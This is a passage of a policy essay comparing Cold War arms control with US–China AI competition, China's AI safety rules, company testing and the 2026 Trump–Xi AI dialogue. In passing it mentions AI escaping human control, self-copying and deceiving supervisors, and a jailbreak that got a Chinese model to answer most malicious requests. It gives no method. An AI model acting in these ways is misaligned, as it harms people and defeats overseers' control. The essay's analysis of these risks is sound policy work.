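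In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. One was a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against such missiles to two sites in each country. *Superintelligence Strategy* says both governments had recognised that good defences could upset the balance that kept either from striking first. Each country used spy satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries later added thousands of warheads.

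The United States helped make Soviet weapons safer by sharing information about *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This was in America's own interest, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that countries have a similar reason to share ways of keeping AI under control. The case is less clear for AI, because a method that makes it reliably follow instructions could also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

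The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated in space. In September 1963, little more than two years after he proposed the Moon landing, Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. Nothing came of it, but in July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, after engineers from both countries had worked together for years on a docking system that fitted both.

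Apollo-Soyuz came six years after the Moon landing, so it could support the view that rivals cooperate once one of them has won. Aschenbrenner proposed roughly this for AI. The United States and its allies would build a lead of perhaps two years, use some of it for safety work, and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted safety rules. But the agreements of 1963 and 1972 count against this view, because the rivals signed them while the arms race was still going on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China might attack before the Americans had finished, and that an American government with a long lead might not use it for safety work.

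Reagan is an odd model for people who oppose agreements with a rival. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of nuclear missiles and let each country send inspectors to the other's bases. He had spent heavily on weapons first, so Andreessen could reply that this pressure made the treaty possible. Even so, Reagan's strategy included an agreement that he thought the Soviets might keep if inspectors checked.

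### Where the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet Union also broke promises. In one alarming case, it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and then greatly expanded a secret programme to make them. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

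Secret Soviet work on smallpox weapons is the best Cold War evidence for the claim that a rival would ignore catastrophic risk. The Soviet government understood the danger of smallpox and helped to fight it, proposing in 1958 that the world eradicate the disease. Yet its scientists still worked on a weapon that could have spread back to their own country.

The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, and laboratories are easy to hide. The Soviets kept their promises better when the Americans could see what they were doing, but not always. They broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The record suggests that an agreement's success depends at least as much on how easily each side can detect cheating as on how much each side wants to win.

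An AI project is harder to hide than a laboratory but easier to hide than a missile silo. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train models across many sites or with far less computing power. DeepSeek's low costs make the second possibility a serious concern.

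Aschenbrenner objects to these precedents on more basic grounds. When the superpowers reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, he notes, each still had thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. But a secret AI project could give a country a decisive advantage if a lead of months is enough. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly answers this objection, because an effective missile defence might also have been decisive, and both countries still agreed to limit such defences. However, missile defences were expensive and unreliable, which made them easier to give up. If superintelligence looked achievable and decisive, the Cold War would offer no close precedent for giving it up.

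China's own Cold War record is another possible precedent for its behaviour. It refused to sign the test ban of 1963, exploded its first bomb the following year and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. This weakens the hope that a country that is behind will accept limits. But China then kept a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers built tens of thousands. It stayed out of the main agreements and, mostly, the arms race, a combination that the four steps don't include.

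### "Better dead than Red"

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares how officials might reason in an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the communists would be worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials could accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed unacceptable. If several powers did this, the result would be "global Russian roulette". If two countries each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of disaster would be 19 percent.

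Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times greater. They quote him as saying that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity, which is almost exactly the reverse of the slogan.

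Both attitudes were American. "Better dead than Red" was an American anti-communist slogan, so it is poor evidence of what the Soviet government would have risked, let alone what the Chinese government would risk now. An American who expects Beijing to gamble like this may be mirror-imaging, the mistake that helped lead American analysts to imagine hundreds of Soviet missiles.

People can also project their beliefs about AI onto a rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a decisive first-mover advantage the "dominance doctrine". Those who hold it also assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. To them, any government that understands AI must want to build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes about what will happen when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up". But Chinese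 leaders could study AI closely and conclude, in line with the paper's other two doctrines, that superintelligence would escape everyone's control, or that AI will change the economy without giving any country the power to defeat all the others. Neither conclusion would give them much reason to race for superintelligence.

Mirror-imaging can also mislead people who favour agreements. A Western scientist who fears AI may assume that Chinese officials do too. Before the biological weapons treaty, American officials had decided that such weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and it was easy to assume that the Soviets would agree. The Soviets made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in their programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had given up their own biological weapons.

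### How the assumption could make itself true

Alibek's colleagues kept working on weapons partly because they thought their rivals were doing the same. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, fears something similar with AI. American executives aim their warnings at Washington, but people in Beijing hear them too. If Chinese leaders believed these warnings, including the claim that a country left behind in AI would be permanently at the mercy of the winner, they could sensibly either hurry to catch up or try to stop American progress, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Americans would then take either response as proof that they had been right about China.

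*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the same complaint about *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the essay helps create the dangerous world it claims only to describe.

This argument depends on which game the countries are playing. Talk could matter a great deal in the trust dilemma, but it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where both countries race anyway. Suppose each government in a trust dilemma will hold back as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so, and both start at 60 percent. An American plan for global dominance lowers China's estimate to 40 percent, and China begins to race. The United States sees this, lowers its own estimate and races as well, so each country's distrust proves correct even though neither wanted a race.

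Chinese officials' 2017 plan suggests that they read what Americans write about AI, but it is harder to show that American words, rather than American actions, have made China speed up. Werner's own examples of Chinese reactions include limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry. American export controls would have given China good reason to take both steps even if no American had ever mentioned a race.

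Aschenbrenner could also reply that Chinese leaders would notice AI without American essays, since he expected them to see the trillion-dollar data centres and the automation of software engineering for themselves. If so, gentler language might have delayed a race but not prevented it. Werner accepts that alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed to AI and the United States were falling behind, but in August 2024 she judged China to be about a year behind.

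People who acted on the assumption that China would race whatever the United States did would find it hard to discover they were wrong. If the United States gave up caution and China then sped up, they would take that as confirmation, and nobody could know whether China would have raced anyway.

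## What China has said and done about AI risk since 2024

China has made enough AI policy since 2024 to test the prediction that it will not slow down for safety. Evidence for the prediction would include a state project to build AGI first, companies releasing powerful models without checking them for catastrophic dangers, or a government refusing to discuss those dangers. The best evidence against it would be a sacrifice, such as a Chinese regulator holding back a leading Chinese model because it was dangerous, or Beijing accepting limits that foreigners could check.

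Speeches are much weaker evidence. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Domestic rules are better evidence, but only if they deal with the relevant danger. A rule that stops chatbots from criticising the Communist Party shows that the government will restrain AI companies, but not that it fears losing control of AI.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

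China's main strategy documents are about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council published its plan for the "AI+" initiative, which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The plan's targets for adoption of AI agents and devices are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models some way behind the frontier. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, uses cautious language about general AI.

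The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power for a single AGI project. This is perhaps the most telling evidence that it isn't racing to build AGI, because China is very short of advanced chips, and spreading them among many competing companies is a poor way to get there first. The state does help to build and connect data centres, but for many customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which leaves open that it might start.

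Some Chinese companies have stated ambitions similar to those of their American competitors. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Zhipu, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai, has the same goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. If one of these companies succeeded, the Chinese government could end up with AGI without having run a project to build it, so it matters a great deal whether Beijing would restrain its companies.

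Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that Chinese leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, while China was trying to catch up, the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. By 2020 many in the Party thought China had largely caught up, and the government cracked down on technology companies. It blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wiped out much of the private tutoring industry.

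China held its companies back, at great expense, only a few years before David Sacks thought it obvious that it would not. But its leaders wanted control over companies and information. The rules they wrote in those years covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and one required platforms to promote "positive energy".

The release of ChatGPT then convinced Chinese leaders that they were behind, at a time when the economy was also in trouble. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed making AI developers guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules that July were considerably softer. A leading Chinese scholar titled an analysis of the change with a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest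 threat to security." Sacks could fairly cite this episode in his favour.

Singer and Sheehan think DeepSeek's success in early 2025 disrupted the pattern. For the first time since 2017, confidence in Chinese technology was rising while the economy was weak, so the two pressures on policy conflicted. If the older pattern still holds, though, a large American lead would make Chinese regulators more lenient. This matters for Americans who want a long lead so that they have time to be careful.

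### Safety policy at home

Chinese officials were writing about losing control of AI well before Trump and Xi discussed it. The table lists the main official steps related to catastrophic risk.

| Date | Step | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Includes the risk that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | Makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance |
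| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | State support for AI research, along with risk monitoring and safety oversight in general terms |
| February 2026 | AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse |
| September 2026 | Third version of the framework | Adds AI agents and open-source models |
| November 2026 | Plans for safety standards and legislation | Standards from development to deployment, with no published timetable |

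The framework is the clearest official statement that AI could escape human control. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces the idea from the 2024 version to the second, which was meant to keep AI from "breaking loose", and then to rules that let users decide what their AI agents may do. But the first two versions were guidance, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

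The benchmark is more practical because it requires running tests. It comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the new version as the most thorough revision so far. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, so it has reason to look for signs of progress, but its newsletters also report a good deal of contrary evidence.

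A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank's ranking doesn't bind China's leadership, but it fits poorly with the idea that Chinese officials are privately terrified of superintelligence.

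Much of the detailed work is about ordinary problems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a report on AI agents that mostly dealt with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, though it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 the authorities began building another benchmark for AI models, aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

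The 2025 law has more authority but less content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the law's new article on AI sits in a chapter that sets out general tasks for the state in supporting and promoting cybersecurity. Stronger rules may follow in the form of planned safety standards. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and others, describes these standards as partly a response to the possibility of AI escaping control. Officials haven't published the text, so it isn't yet possible to know what developers would have to do.

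The AI rules that Chinese regulators visibly enforce concern matters other than catastrophic risk. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration punished apps, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, has been in force since January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million. It may be the most binding rule on catastrophic risk in either country. American companies said that state laws of this kind would give China the lead.

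China has an established system for checking models before the public can use them, which the United States mostly lacks. Since 2023, companies have had to assess their chatbots and register them with regulators. The checks mainly cover what the chatbots say, particularly about politics. Regulators could add tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons or tries to evade supervision, and CAICT already has some of these tests. If regulators required models to pass them before registration, the assumption that China will ignore catastrophic risk would be very hard to defend.

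In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Party, on AI. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Party to race once it understood this kind of self-improvement, but Zheng, one of the Party's own advisers, understood it and gave a warning. We don't know whether he said the same thing to the Politburo, or what its members thought of it.

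### What the companies test and publish

In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to define unacceptable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Chinese companies have since made promises of their own, which, like the Seoul commitments, nobody can enforce. China Daily notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions voluntary commitments by 17 companies, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance.

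American developers generally publish more about dangerous capabilities than Chinese ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have written policies for dealing with these capabilities, and usually release long safety reports with their main models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C, and both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The grades relied heavily on what companies disclosed. This puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because they may report to a regulator what an American company would publish. No company in either country got better than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people.

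Tests of the models have also found weaknesses. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested several models using a common trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The gap is too large to dismiss just because the department had an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese AI. It is some of the best evidence for the view that Chinese developers care less about misuse, but it covers only one developer, and a model's refusals reveal little about whether people could lose control of it.

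Concordia AI now runs its own tests on a platform introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform follows models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and checks them for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It was the first in China devoted to catastrophic risks. A May 2026 report listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

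Chinese researchers were working on AI safety earlier than the race comparisons suggest. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, covering subjects such as power-seeking and the misuse of AI in biology. Eleven research groups produced a substantial share of them. But DeepSeek and Alibaba don't necessarily use this research before releasing a model.

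Publishing model weights may matter more than any missing safety report. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and argues that the Party treats such systems as instruments of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Chinese developers reply that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Both points seem partly right. Open models also let companies with few chips win customers cheaply, so a company may publish one without carefully judging whether it is safe.

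### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

China and the United States held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a short statement of principle with no way to verify that either side was following it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings. The specific arrangements for this communication date from September.

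Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI guardrails with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington. The Americans proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the same time.

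After the summit, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) listed two measures on AI. The countries would hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had confirmed both measures, but it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

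The two governments described some of the outcomes differently, even down to the name of the technology.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | The official list of results refers to "AI" |
| Regular dialogue (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
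| People involved in major military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |
| Sharing ways to test models before release (November) | Bessent expected it before the meeting | Not mentioned |

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and the comparison is fairly good. The 1963 hotline also let two rivals talk in an emergency while they kept building weapons, and neither had to trust the other to use it. But both governments knew what a nuclear emergency would look like. An AI incident might be a stolen model, an agent loose on the internet or a laboratory test that went badly, and a government might not want to admit to any of these.

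In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for China-U.S. relations in general. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account, adds that Trump suggested more cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence". It uses that American term in describing Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI in describing Xi's.

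The next day, Bessent went further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called it a major achievement that both leaders wanted people involved in any major military action. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. But neither government seems to have published a text, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on guardrails, which the Chinese accounts don't mention.

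Before the meeting, Bessent had also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue, because each side could learn from the other's tests without giving up much.

None of the three meetings limited how powerful AI may become, how much computing power companies may use or how fast either country may develop the technology. There were no inspections because there were no limits to check. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in September, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting worse.

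The Americans seem to have been at least as opposed to limits as the Chinese. After the Washington summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

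### Why China distrusts American calls to slow down

Some Chinese commentators read American calls to slow AI down as containment, an attempt to stop China from catching up. They have some grounds for suspicion. In 2026 Dario Amodei wanted to slow AI development, but he had spent years arguing that the United States should deny China advanced chips to keep democracies ahead. A Chinese official might suspect that a pause would preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons for similar reasons.

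Official Chinese statements are hard to reconcile with an agreement of that kind. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes using technological monopolies and sanctions to obstruct them. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship meant rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). By that definition, a slowdown that froze the current ranking would be unfair, as would the export controls.

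Beijing prefers broad rules that every country helps to write. In October 2026 Wang called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Chinese experts have supplied some detail. A committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, proposed that the United Nations coordinate cross-border evaluations, early warnings and emergency responses. These measures would help governments notice a dangerous model but wouldn't by themselves stop anyone from building one.

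China has been wary of commitments on military AI too. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on using military AI responsibly. China did not, even though the document wasn't legally binding. So it would be a mistake to treat Xi's calls for human control as an offer of arms control.

### Concern, positioning or weakness

Chinese leaders may be cautious because they fear catastrophe, because talking about safety helps them diplomatically, or because they are behind and want everyone to slow down. More than one of these reasons could apply, perhaps to the same official.

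The best evidence that China's concern is genuine comes from documents that have little use as propaganda. A technical benchmark that tests whether models deceive their supervisors, for example, would be unlikely to impress Washington. The first governance framework also came out before DeepSeek's R1 and before Trump returned to office. But officials have mostly chosen measures that place little burden on Chinese companies, and they still let developers publish the weights of very capable models.

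Diplomatic positioning explains the speeches better than it explains the benchmarks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing came to the May summit wanting to head off tariffs and export controls and to buy time. While an American president is sure to refuse global rules, China can also call for them and appear responsible, particularly to poorer countries that use its open models, without having to keep a promise. If positioning were the main motive, Chinese interest in safety talks should fade once Washington eased its chip restrictions or it became clear that the talks would not change them.

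Weakness would give China a good reason to want a joint slowdown, since a pause hurts the leader most, but it explains domestic safety rules less well. According to Singer and Sheehan, China responded to falling behind in 2022 by making life easier for its companies. The safety measures since 2025 came when leaders were more confident, which fits the older habit of tightening control in good times. It would be informative if China fell well behind again and regulators kept the tests for loss of control while relaxing other rules, and even more informative if China took the lead and still wanted limits.

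Americans could also learn whether Beijing would accept equal limits, with inspections in both countries, by proposing them, which Washington has not done. A refusal would support Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty is hopeless, though not necessarily Sacks's view that China doesn't care about the danger, because a government can fear AI and still not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

A smaller test may come first. At some point a Chinese company will probably have a serious incident with an AI agent, and officials in Beijing will have to decide whether to tell the Americans.
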